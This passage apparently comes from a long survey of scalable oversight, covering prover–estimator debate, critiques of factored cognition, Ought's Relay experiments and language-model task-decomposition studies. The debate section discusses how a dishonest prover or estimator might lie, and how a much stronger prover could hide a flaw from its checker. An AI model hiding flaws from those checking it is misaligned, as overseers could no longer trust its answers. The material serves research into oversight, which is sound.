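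Suppose the prover picks a subclaim and says that 75 per cent is too low, and the next round is the last. Three times in four, the human judge finds the subclaim true, and the prover gains 0.25. Once in four, the judge finds it false, and the prover loses 0.75. The average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better. To gain on average, the prover would have to know where the factor is, and it is no better than the estimator at finding factors.

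An honest prover can catch an estimator that lies because the stakes are multiplied by ρ each round, where ρ describes the *stability* of the breakdown. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Take ρ = 4, and suppose the right answer is yes but the estimator gives it only 60 per cent, an error of 0.4. If its probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, they contradict the 60 per cent and the prover collects. If it adjusts them to fit, stability means that at least one must be off by 0.1 or more, and the prover picks the worst. The estimator can spread the error thinner again in the next round, but the prover's gain doesn't shrink:

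| When the estimator becomes accurate | Its remaining error, at least | Stake | Prover's gain, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Round 3 | 0.025 | 16 | 0.4 |

If the estimator never becomes accurate, the human judge exposes the error in the last round. Lying at the start did help the estimator a little, because the protocol rewards the prover slightly based on how well its answer matches the estimator's first probability. But the stake there is only 0.25, so the estimator saved 0.1 by lying and lost at least 0.4.

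The main theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim that may come up and its breakdown is ρ-stable, it can earn at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average for almost every question, whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of rounds before the human judge decides. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

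where η is a small margin. A prover that wants to earn as much as possible therefore has to answer correctly. The second part needs no stability, so obfuscated arguments lose even when the dishonest prover chose the breakdown.

The estimator can be a fairly small computation that calls on the prover's own abilities. But the size allowed by the theorem grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the proof's construction can't be run, because it repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for questions this hard. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

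### Honest arguments that still lose

How demanding stability is depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. Suppose twelve studies have tested a drug, and the claim is that most of them found it effective. If eight found it effective, overturning two of those would remove the majority. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. In a proof whose twelve steps must all be right, one wrong step is enough to break the proof, so ρ is 12.

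With ρ = 4, five rounds of debate need on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates before training gets a useful signal. With ρ = 12, the number is nearly 250,000, which is no better than picking one of twelve subclaims at random in each round. The designers have to set ρ in advance. If they set it at 4, a correct proof with twelve necessary steps can lose because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and leaving the less precise ones to debate.

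The definition of stability has needed correcting. In the original version, as Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe it in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the estimator could make each probability conditional on the earlier subclaims being true. The first definition of stability also used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and co-authored the 2026 revision, which defines stability using the overall probability of each subclaim.

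In a comment on the 2025 account, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, because she wanted a way to accept the honest arguments as well as reject the dishonest ones. She still sees some hope that debaters usually know a compact and stable argument for what they believe, and that the people in her experiments didn't look for one. Irving agreed with her and confirmed that the protocol assumes two models with similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide a flaw that the estimator has no way to suspect.

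Experiments have not settled the matter. According to Irving, the scalable oversight studies that followed the 2020 work were too weak to detect obfuscation. The July 2026 revision still lists training language models with the protocol as an open problem and recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update. The theorem assumes the estimator responds to a prover whose strategy is already fixed, so the order of moves matters in training as well as within a debate.

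Judging how pieces of evidence depend on one another is also difficult. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. For example, twelve drug studies might all rely on the same faulty measurement. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator can express this by giving a high probability to all twelve being wrong together, but only if it already suspects the shared fault.

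## Whether a good breakdown can be chosen before the problem is understood

Wu and colleagues could divide a novel before anyone had read it because every passage needed the same treatment. Most hard questions can't be divided by a uniform rule like this, and critics of factored cognition argue that most of the work of answering them is finding the right split. If they are right, a worker who has to write her whole breakdown at the start must do the hardest part when she knows the least about the question.

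*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives an example of a puzzle where this could happen: count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. For 5, there are six ways (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1). A worker's first idea might be to ask about 99 and add a 1 to each sum. This misses every sum without a 1 in it, such as 3+2 in the small case. Trying to count those might lead her to a better question: how many ways are there to write n using only numbers up to m? Call this W(n, m). Each sum either leaves m out or contains it at least once, and in the second case removing one m leaves a sum for n − m. So

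W(n, m) = W(n, m − 1) + W(n − m, m)

and the answer to the puzzle is W(100, 99). With this formula, she could write the entire breakdown in one piece, but she found it only because her first split failed.

### Switching between asking and solving

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, based an objection on this kind of experience. He compares H, who has an hour at the top of an HCH tree, with D, who thinks about the same problem alone for a hundred years. Both split the problem into subquestions and choose each one based on earlier answers. But D can switch between asking and solving millions of times, while H can switch only as many times as fit in an hour. Harth calls this the *alternating problem*.

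H also has an advantage, because she immediately gets a proper answer to any subquestion that isn't too hard, whereas D may make only slight progress on each of hers. To compare the two, Harth assigns each question q a difficulty d(q) and measures progress on it with a number y. The question is solved when y reaches d(q), so the comparison depends on how much each answer adds to y.

Harth thinks some problems plainly need more subquestions than others, so each answer can't resolve a fixed share of the difficulty. In an easy exercise on complex numbers, one good subquestion nearly solves the problem. In a harder exercise about "nilpotent" operators, asking what the word means is only a small step. For the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, asking what mathematicians have proved about gaps between primes barely helps.

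He therefore assumes that each answer adds a fixed share, c, of the progress so far, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Starting from 1, progress after t questions is

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose c is 0.5 and H has time for 20 questions. Her progress reaches 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If D gets only a thousandth as much from each question, D's progress after t questions is 1.0005ᵗ, which overtakes H's after about 16,200 questions. At five seconds each, that takes less than a day. H can never get past 3,300, so she fails on any problem that needs more, even when everyone below her answers perfectly.

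One-piece breakdowns do worst in the model. However many questions a worker lists, none can benefit from the answers to the others, so she switches from asking to solving only once. Sequential breakdowns do better, but their performance is still limited.

A worker can get past that ceiling by handing the question and the answers so far to a fresh copy, if her notes preserve enough of her understanding. Suppose each worker has time for k questions and her notes preserve a share s of her progress. Each worker then multiplies the progress by s(1 + c)ᵏ, and the chain moves forward as long as this factor is greater than 1. If c is 0.5 and each worker has time for 20 questions, preserving 1/3,000 of her progress would be enough. If she has time for only one question, her notes would have to preserve more than two thirds of it.

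So the limit on switching matters less than what gets lost in writing. Harth treats that loss as a separate *translation problem*, which arises because whatever one worker learns has to be written down before another can use it. Skills that take many examples to learn are hard to convey in text. A helper may also find something more important to the whole problem than the question she was asked, and leave it out because she doesn't know what the whole problem is. Harth believes a central concept of his own series began as a footnote. This difficulty arises whenever work is divided among people with little context, whether they write their questions in advance or one at a time.

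### Asking for an approach first

Ought suggests that workers first ask what approach to take, which makes finding a good split a subquestion like any other. Harth doubts that this does much to answer his objection. If good questions depend on earlier answers, finding the best ones should be about as hard as solving the problem. A worker could ask for advice again later, but she would have to explain everything she had learned since.

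His evidence is partly introspective. When he began his series, he asked himself what questions are about, which led to a post called "Target systems". Neither that post nor another early one, "Dependency Graphs", turned out to answer a useful question, but he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing them.

How well the reply works depends on whether anyone in the system already knows a method. A helper who has met the puzzle about sums before can supply W(n, m). Otherwise, the helpers have to try something, see it fail and try again. They can do this without the top worker seeing it and report only the plan that worked, which saves her time. But the same limits apply to them, so asking for an approach moves the alternation further down the tree without removing it.

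Harth exempts debate from the alternating problem, because a debater can split an argument it already understands. One of his examples is a proof about operators on a seven-dimensional space, which relies on the equation

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

A judge who remembers school algebra can check this line without knowing what an operator is. The debater can pick it out as a separate claim only because they have the whole proof. Harth estimated that debate had about an 80 per cent chance of not failing for a fundamental reason, though he noted that the figure was inflated because practical problems might stop debate first.

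### The helper who has already left

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has a different worry, which is that people often don't know in advance when their knowledge will matter. In his example, someone sits quietly in a team meeting until a colleague suggests an idea, then speaks up because she tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, she would have presented her report and left before the idea came up.

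Byrnes thinks understanding works like this within one person's mind as well. A person can safely rely on a rough rule as long as the exceptions can still come to mind. For example, a programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because she remembers one exception when she sees a file path and another when she sees code for a user interface.

In hardware projects he worked on, the best way to solve a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, or a problem with a chip to reconsider what the users needed. Teams of ten found these solutions by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. He expects that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would fail completely.

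Choosing questions one at a time doesn't solve this, because the worker at the top has to know there is something to ask. Allowing revision helps only a little more. She could write to an earlier helper again, but only if she suspected a conflict. A persistent tree would eventually show the helper's workspace to somebody, but that person would not see the new plan that made the old finding relevant.

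The objection is weaker when the workers are copies of one model. The copy that writes the final plan knows as much about file paths as the others, so the tree loses only what helpers discovered while doing their own tasks. A designer could recover some of that by showing each draft of the plan to every earlier helper and asking for objections. With 100 helpers and ten drafts, this would take 1,000 extra questions. The designer would also have to keep each helper's findings available and give each helper enough time to understand a plan that covers far more than its own task.

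### Passing a program from person to person

Ought's Relay project, originally Buck Shlegeris's idea, tested whether people could build on one another's work. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes it as a way to see what strategies people would come up with if the software didn't force them to use a tree of questions and answers.

The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player saw only the problem. Every ten minutes, a new player took over the code and shared notes, until someone produced the right answer, which the website could confirm. Each player could reorganise the notes, rewrite the code or abandon the plan. Relay therefore allowed almost unlimited revision, but players knew what earlier players had been thinking only through the notes and code.

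Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems between September and November 2018 and solved four, in 48 hours of work. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average of twelve hours per solved problem is much higher, partly because much of the time went into problems that nobody finished. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, and so at most fifty minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either.

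Some chains did build on earlier work. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly extended what they received and reached the right answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth. Players also invented ways to save the next person's time, such as adding labels in square brackets and crossing out abandoned ideas.

The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line. The program had to track which digits a number contained, and that line marked the first digit as absent, so the program would presumably treat 9876543210 as having no 9. Every player who received the faulty line was free to correct it, but that freedom didn't help because none of them found the error in ten minutes.

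In a comment on the write-up, one player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast primality test, which a player could write without understanding the rest of the problem.

With a ten-minute limit, this overhead can take up most of a player's time. If reading takes six minutes and writing notes takes two, a ten-minute player has two minutes left for the problem. A thirty-minute player has 22, which is eleven times as much working time from a limit three times as long. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has said that he would have been much more optimistic with about thirty minutes per person. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more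 than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. For an easier one, he thought the fifth person might ignore the notes and solve it.

Notes can also do harm by being too convincing. Goldhaber and Evans cite a related study in which people took turns improving how they used a tool and could pass on only limited information. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory led people to stop experimenting too early. Similarly, people may leave a breakdown unchanged, even though they are all allowed to change it, because the notes make it look settled.

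Relay provides little evidence on whether revising a plan works better than fixing it in advance, because no group had to follow a fixed plan. Nobody carefully compared the teams with people working alone, either. The players were inexperienced, and Goldhaber later wrote that the poor results might have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. The players also hadn't agreed on a method beforehand. Shlegeris had imagined them keeping a list of tasks at the top of the notes: investigate approaches A, B and C, summarise each, then pursue the most promising and return to the summaries if it fails. One commenter suggested that every few turns somebody should do nothing but tidy up, and one player remembered at least one team thinking of this on its own.

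### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was much more critical of Relay. In a 2022 post that he called an uncharitable rant, he repeated a participant's account that the notes were mostly useless and people kept redoing work. According to the participant, one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought the official write-up basically agreed, though its account of Prize Strings is more encouraging.

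Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail as real ones do. He thinks most people in a bureaucracy honestly want to help, so better intentions wouldn't fix it. Organisations instead lack people who can coordinate the parts, he says, and clean boundaries between one person's task and another's. He gives the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one than the two together.

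Commenters objected that companies with more employees often achieve more. Wentworth replied that the question is whether a group can succeed when nobody does more than a small, simple piece. He accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But a general method for hard problems has to divide every subproblem that comes up, and he argues that one that people can't divide could ruin the result.

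Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought the comparison with companies was misleading. Economic theories of why organisations waste effort mostly assume that people want different things, and copies of one person would not. Copies would also be cheap, so a tree could devote far more labour to coordination. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have trouble finding out how much their choices burden each other. Another commenter supported him by describing a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. Wei Dai replied that such negotiation only takes labour, which shouldn't matter much when labour is free, and asked why free labour and shared goals would still not be enough.

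Wentworth also worried about which messages would travel up a very large tree. A worker far down might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is catchy, each worker may pass it on whether or not it is true, even if everyone is honest.

In the reply that Wentworth found most persuasive, Shah argued that designers need to teach a working method to a model only once, whereas teaching it to a thousand employees takes a thousand times as much effort as teaching it to one. Designers can therefore use a much more elaborate method than any company could. This would probably have helped in Relay, where players spent much of their time working out how to read and write notes. An elaborate method helps less with choosing how to split a problem, unless the same way of finding a split works for many problems. Wentworth said that if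 amplification depends on this advantage, people should be testing such methods now.

Wentworth's objection applies equally to one-piece and sequential breakdowns, since in both a worker can only send questions down and answers up. It applies less to groups that can reorganise themselves. When asked to imagine many copies of himself, he said they would refuse to be a bureaucracy but would do fine as something like a society, with small teams, forums and rewards for solving problems. A commenter noted that strong HCH, where workers can write to each other directly, could support some of this if the workers used its tools reliably.

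### An exercise from a book nobody has read

Ought set itself a test that includes most of these difficulties. It wanted people with little time to solve a hard textbook exercise together without having read the book. They could ask helpers to look up definitions and theorems, but such an exercise usually requires skills that readers pick up from earlier examples. Harth put the chance that Ought would fail at 85 per cent, assuming the hardest exercise in a book, thirty minutes per person and an arrangement like strong HCH. Before writing his series, he would have said 50 to 60 per cent.

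The main obstacle in this example is the worker's lack of knowledge, not the timing of her questions. Even if she chose each question after reading the last answer, she would have trouble judging the answers, because revising the plan doesn't teach her the subject. The example therefore counts against any division of work among workers who start with too little knowledge. It counts less against dividing work among copies of a model that has already learned the material.

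Ought chose the test because a success would be informative, but a failure would not have ruled amplification out. Ought's early results on easier tasks were inconclusive. At the end of 2018, it thought its participants could learn to reliably answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with more practice and more time per question. It described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and suspected that the experiments hadn't yet reached the most difficult part.

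### How much a breakdown has to help

Most of these critics require more of a breakdown than Christiano and colleagues, who only need it to make several copies of X somewhat better than one. Relay looks better by this lower standard.

Wentworth compares a group with one person who works for as long as they all do together. To tell whether amplification can begin, the useful comparison is with one person who has ten minutes and no notes. She would rarely finish a problem that takes at least twenty minutes, so the players who solved Prize Strings by building on earlier work probably did better than most of them would have done alone in ten minutes. This is a guess, because Ought didn't measure how often a single player could succeed in that time.

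Small gains can compound over many rounds. If each round of amplification made X 10 per cent better on some measure and distillation lost nothing, X would be a hundred times better after about 48 rounds. If distillation lost 5 per cent each time, it would take about 105 rounds. If it lost 10 per cent, X would get slightly worse every round, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99.

The argument also depends on the gains continuing, and Harth's ceiling suggests they might stop. As X improves, H can give it larger subquestions and needs fewer of them, which raises the ceiling. But H may still need more than an hour to understand some problems well enough to ask anything useful. She could then let X choose the subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues suggest for later stages of training, but she would be relying on a breakdown she might not have been able to find or judge herself. The low standard is enough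 to show that training can start with mediocre breakdowns, but not that it will reach the problems people most want solved or produce a system as capable as those trained in other ways.

Part of Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to the trained X, because X can ignore the tree and handle a whole problem in one call, using everything it knows at once. But X still learns from answers that the tree produces. If Ought had trained X on the longest Relay chain, X would have learned from the output of a program that 41 people had failed to fix.

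## Experiments with fixed and revised breakdowns in language models

Fixed and revised plans are easier to compare with language models than with teams of people like those in Relay, since an experimenter can give one model the same tasks twice and change only when it fixes its breakdown of each task. Few published experiments do exactly that. Most compare whole systems, which also differ in prompts, memory and number of calls. They also measure only task success, such as whether a simulated mug ends up clean and in the right cabinet, so an overseer can't use a high score to decide whether to trust an answer that nobody can check.

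### Early methods

In Successive Prompting (2022), the model writes one simple question, answers it, and uses the answer to write the next, stopping when no questions remain. It decomposes the task sequentially, without revising earlier questions or answers.

ADaPT, which Prasad and colleagues published in 2024, has the model attempt the whole task first and splits it only if the attempt fails, then treats each part the same way. Suppose a direct attempt takes one call, while splitting the task, solving four parts and combining the results takes six. If a direct attempt succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes 1 + 6(1 − p) calls on average. This is fewer than six when p is greater than 1/6, so trying first often saves calls, provided the system can tell when an attempt has failed.

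In DeAR (2024), after the model answers a subquestion, it uses the answer to update its earlier reasoning higher up in the tree.

Since then, some systems have had the model write more of its breakdown in advance, and others have let it change more of the breakdown while it works. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to get better answers by using more computation, gives reasons for both. When people fix the steps in advance, the model doesn't have to plan, its results vary less, and the designers can require a check that the model might omit. But fixed steps can't adapt to an unusual input. A model can write steps to suit the input, though it may leave out a necessary one or add irrelevant ones. A popular compromise is for people to write the outline and the model to fill in the details.

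### A list with placeholders at every level

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, have the model write each level of the breakdown as one list. The model gives every part a name, and a later part can use that name as a placeholder. In one of their tasks, the model has to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. With four words, the breakdown could be:

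```
P-1   Replace each word with its length: maple, ox, river, tea.    5, 2, 5, 3
P-2   Reverse the following list: {P-1}.                           3, 5, 2, 5
```

If P-2 is still too hard, the model can split it further, but only after P-1 has an answer. By then P-2 contains actual numbers, so the model might reverse 5, 2 and 5, 3 separately and put the second result in front of the first. The model completes each list of parts before any of them has an answer, but later lists can depend on earlier answers. However, the model can't replace P-2 if P-1 produces something unexpected.

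The experiments ran Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, on 100 problems at each of six sizes. They compared the method with *chain-of-thought* prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and *least-to-most* prompting, where it lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order. To even out the computation, the model produced several solutions under each baseline and chose the answer most consistent with the rest.

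Splitting brought no benefit on short problems. For reversing word lengths, the recursive method overtook chain-of-thought between five and seven words. On the simpler task of picking one letter from each word and joining the letters, it overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words when the prompt contained examples of the same task. With general examples and slightly different instructions, it overtook chain-of-thought between 10 and 20 words.

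Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues explain this crossover with a formula. Suppose the model splits a problem correctly with probability s, merges the results correctly with probability m, and solves the parts with probabilities a₁ to a_w. If every step has to be right, then

accuracy with splitting = s × m × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w

No factor can be greater than 1, so splitting can only help if s × m is higher than the accuracy of solving the problem directly. If s and m are both 95 per cent and each of four parts is solved with 99 per cent accuracy, the formula gives about 87 per cent. That is worse than direct solving if the model gets 90 per cent right that way, but much better if it gets only 50 per cent.

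The method also has a limited way to recover from mistakes, which the formula omits. The merging prompt tells the model that it may correct the partial solutions. For example, if the model wrote a placeholder incorrectly, P-2 might read "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. When merging, the model can notice this and solve the original problem directly, but it doesn't repair the faulty breakdown.

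The recursive method finished sooner than the baselines in these experiments, but Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that the baselines would have been faster without the repeated solutions. The methods also differed in several ways. The recursive method gives each part its own short prompt, while the baselines work through the whole problem in one long text. The recursive method's advantage on long lists could come from the short prompts and have little to do with when the model chose its subquestions.

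### Planning once and repairing the result

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner experiment in *OneDayAgent*. Their system handles everyday requests that may involve searching the web, editing files and producing a document such as a report or a slide deck. It writes an ordered list of up to six subtasks, then carries them out in turn without revising the list. Within a subtask, the model follows *ReAct*, a loop in which it reasons, takes one action and reads the result before choosing the next. When all the subtasks are finished, the model compares the final product with the original request and repairs any defects it finds in the product.

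Zheng and colleagues switched the planning and the final check on and off separately, using the same model, GLM-5.2, on the same 104 tasks. Another language model scored the results against a list of criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 9 |
| Plan only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 3 |
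| Check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 5 |

The fixed plan and the final check each raised the score by 3.3 percentage points. The check added about two minutes per task, and the plan added more than ten. Adding the plan to the check raised the score by another 1.7 points and took 24 more minutes. On 12 of the tasks, the model did better with neither the plan nor the check than with both.

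Chance probably accounts for part of these differences. With the check alone, the reported repair rate was 3.9 per cent, or about four tasks if the rate is a share of tasks, yet the number of tasks scoring zero fell by seven. The check doesn't change the product unless it leads to a repair, so some of the improvement must have come from ordinary variation between runs. The results support having a plan, though it took considerably more time. They don't show whether a revisable plan would have done better, because no version of the experiment let the model change its list of subtasks.

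### Editing a plan while an agent acts

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) let the plan change in *MetaDecomp*. Their system builds on earlier methods that react to feedback, such as ADaPT, and adds a memory of procedures that worked on similar tasks. They tested it on two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it away. In ScienceWorld, it does simple experiments such as growing a plant or measuring a temperature.

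During training, another language model analyzes successful runs and learns which facts about progress matter. If it records only that the agent is holding the mug, it can't distinguish runs where the mug still needs washing from runs where it doesn't. It can then add a field for cleanliness and sort the old runs again. The memory stores procedures that lead from one state of progress to another, such as from "held, not known to be clean" to "clean and in place". The memory stays fixed during testing, but the plan for each task can change.

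A task proceeds as follows:

1. The system starts with a plan that a separate planning method, called MPO, wrote for the task.
2. The model rewrites this plan with the help of the memory. It can replace, insert or delete steps.
3. The agent works through the plan until the feedback shows that it has stopped making progress.
4. The model fills in the progress fields from what the agent has observed. A step in the plan doesn't count as evidence that anything has happened.
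5. If the memory contains exactly this state, the model chooses up to three later states to aim for. The system then retrieves up to three of the shortest routes to each, with every procedure stored along them.
6. The model proposes edits and the agent continues with the new plan. This can happen up to 12 times per task.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in a cabinet, and the first plan forgot the washing. The agent has picked up the mug and stalled. The fields show that it is holding the mug, that the mug isn't known to be clean, and that it isn't in place. The memory has a procedure that starts from this state, with washing followed by placing. The model needs only the washing, because the plan already has a step for placing:

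```
Before the edit                  After the edit
1  Find a mug.                   1  Find a mug.
2  Pick it up.                   2  Pick it up.
                                 3  Wash it at the sink.
3  Put it in the cabinet.        4  Put it in the cabinet.
```

During a run, each edit has to refer to an existing step. The model can insert steps before or after it, or replace it with a single new step. If the old plan has steps d₁ to dₙ, the new plan is

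u₁ d′₁ v₁ u₂ d′₂ v₂ … uₙ d′ₙ vₙ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the steps inserted before and after step i, and d′ᵢ is the old step or its replacement. In the example, u₃ is "Wash it at the sink", the other insertions are empty, and no step has a replacement.

These rules allow more than Ought's append-only workspace, where a worker can add only at the end, but they don't allow deletion, so a plan can never get shorter during a run. If a plan includes washing a mug that turns out to be clean, the model can replace that step with something harmless, such as walking to the cabinet, or leave it and rely on the agent, which chooses its own actions, to see that washing is unnecessary. The model can't move a step directly, but it can get the same effect with replacements. If putting the mug away comes before washing it, the model can replace each step with the other.

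### Where the improvement came from

The experiments used small models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the average over three runs, as a success rate for ALFWorld and a score out of 100 for ScienceWorld. The tokens used per task are in brackets. The agent without a plan used ReAct.

| Simulation and model size | No plan | MPO's plan | Plan rewritten from memory, then revised |
|---|---|---|---|
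| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 69.4 (57,000) | 79.9 (48,000) | 86.3 (54,000) |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 79.6 (49,000) | 90.3 (40,000) | 94.5 (43,000) |
| ScienceWorld, 8 billion | 48.3 (141,000) | 51.8 (130,000) | 57.1 (95,000) |
| ScienceWorld, 9 billion | 56.5 (150,000) | 55.8 (130,000) | 69.5 (103,000) |
| ScienceWorld, 27 billion | 73.6 (90,000) | 73.4 (76,000) | 82.1 (74,000) |

Wang and colleagues don't say outright that the MPO agent never changes its plan. If it never does, the first two columns of results compare an agent that chooses each action as it goes with one that follows a plan written beforehand. The plan raised scores by about ten points in the household tasks but made almost no difference in the science tasks with the two newer models. It reduced token use in all five settings. Part of the benefit may come from what the planner had learned in its own training, which the agent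 without a plan didn't have.

The last column looks like a success for revision, but the full system does two things that the MPO agent doesn't. It rewrites the plan before acting, and it edits the plan along the way. Other results in the paper help to separate the two:

| Set-up | Before acting | While acting | ALFWorld, 4 billion | ScienceWorld, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | MPO's plan | No revision described | 79.9 | 55.8 |
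| Empty memory | MPO's plan | Edits based on observations | 77.4 | 54.6 |
| Memory only while acting | MPO's plan | Edits based on observations and memory | 79.1 | 56.9 |
| Full system | MPO's plan, rewritten with memory | Edits based on observations and memory | 86.3 | 69.5 |

In the first three set-ups the agent starts with the same plan, and the scores are nearly the same whether or not the model can edit it. The large improvement appears only when the model rewrites the plan before the first action. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from a better starting plan.

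No run combined the rewritten plan with a ban on later edits, which is the main gap in this comparison. The published results therefore can't rule out that editing becomes useful once the plan is good enough to need only small corrections. The figures for using memory only while acting also come from single runs, in which the full system scored 88.8 and 72.2. The figure of 77.4 is an average over six kinds of household task, and a second evaluation of the same set-up gave 78.6.

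The method that writes the first plan can matter even when the plan is edited later. When Wang and colleagues kept the memory but replaced MPO's plans with plans from three other methods, success on ALFWorld fell from 86.3 per cent to between 74.6 and 77.6 per cent. Training a new memory with each method raised it to between 82.1 and 85.1 per cent. ADaPT, one of the three, did slightly worse than the other two, but it supplied only the starting plans, so the experiment did not test splitting tasks after they fail.

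These conditions favour planning in advance, because the household tasks come in six types and the agent had practised all of them. Critics of factored cognition doubt that a person can choose a good breakdown before understanding the problem, but here much of that understanding came from solving similar problems beforehand.

The memory saves tokens on each task, but training uses them, about 37 million with the 9-billion-parameter model. The finished system saved about 27,000 tokens per science task compared with MPO, so it would need to solve nearly 1,400 tasks to offset the training.

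### When revision made things worse

An average can hide large losses on particular tasks. In ScienceWorld's genetics experiments, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 52.0 with MPO's plan but only 18.8 when it could edit that plan but had no memory. On the other 196 tasks, it scored slightly higher with editing, about 57.3 against 56.1. The genetics category has only 15 tasks and scores vary a lot between runs, but a drop of 33 points is hard to attribute to chance alone. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. With memory, the score rose to 48.9, still below the 57.0 of the agent with no plan.

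In the household experiments, edits seemed to lower success on tasks that involved moving one object and raise it on tasks that involved moving two. For one object, success was 97.2 per cent with MPO's plan and 87.5 per cent with edits but no memory. For two, it was 64.7 per cent with the plan and 72.5 per cent with edits. This may be because edits can only worsen a short plan that is already right, while a longer plan has more to correct. But the differences amount to two or three of the 24 one-object tasks and one or two of the 17 two-object tasks.

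A revision step doesn't guarantee a good result. AdaPlanner, a 2023 method that also changes its plan in response to feedback, solved 14 per cent of household tasks with the smaller model and 12 per cent with the larger one. It failed almost all tasks except those that involve examining an object under a lamp, of which it solved 96 per cent and 85 per cent respectively. This unevenness is probably due more to how well its program suited these models than to revision in general.

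Memory can also mislead the planner. An agent that had learned only to pick things up and put them down solved 51 per cent of the tasks that required cooling an object first, compared with 71 per cent for an agent with no memory. The stored procedure matched the beginning and end of the new task but left out the cooling, and the agent tended to put the object down too early.

To see how general this was, Wang and colleagues gave the agent its household memory on 480 tasks from eight other collections, including shopping and arithmetic. Another model judged beforehand how much of each task the memory covered, without seeing how the agent performed:

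| How much the memory covered | Tasks | Solved without memory | Solved with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the task | 83 | 56 | 66 |
| Part of the task | 265 | 186 | 178 |
| Little of the task | 132 | 36 | 37 |

The memory helped when it fitted well and did little when it didn't fit, probably because the system found no matching state to retrieve. When it fitted partly, as it did for more than half the tasks, the agent solved eight fewer. This small loss in such a large group left an overall gain of only three tasks out of 480. The result applies to the whole system, since the memory influenced both the starting plan and the later edits.

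Relay players had a related problem with notes that looked more settled than they were. A familiar procedure can similarly make an incomplete plan look finished to the agent. If the agent revises its plan only when progress stalls, it won't correct this while it is moving confidently towards the wrong result.

### Breakdowns written as code

A model can combine planning with revision by editing a list of steps, or by writing its breakdown as a program, running part of it and then writing more. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system of the second kind, which keeps a long text, such as a large collection of documents, in a Python session outside the model's prompt. The model writes code to search or divide the text, and the code can call a language model on the pieces.

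Suppose the text consists of 200 reports of medical trials, and the question is how many of them used a placebo. The model might begin with this code:

```
question = "Did this trial use a placebo? Reply yes, no or unclear.\n"
answers = llm_query_batched([question + report for report in context])
unclear = [r for r, a in zip(context, answers) if a == "unclear"]
print(len(unclear))
```

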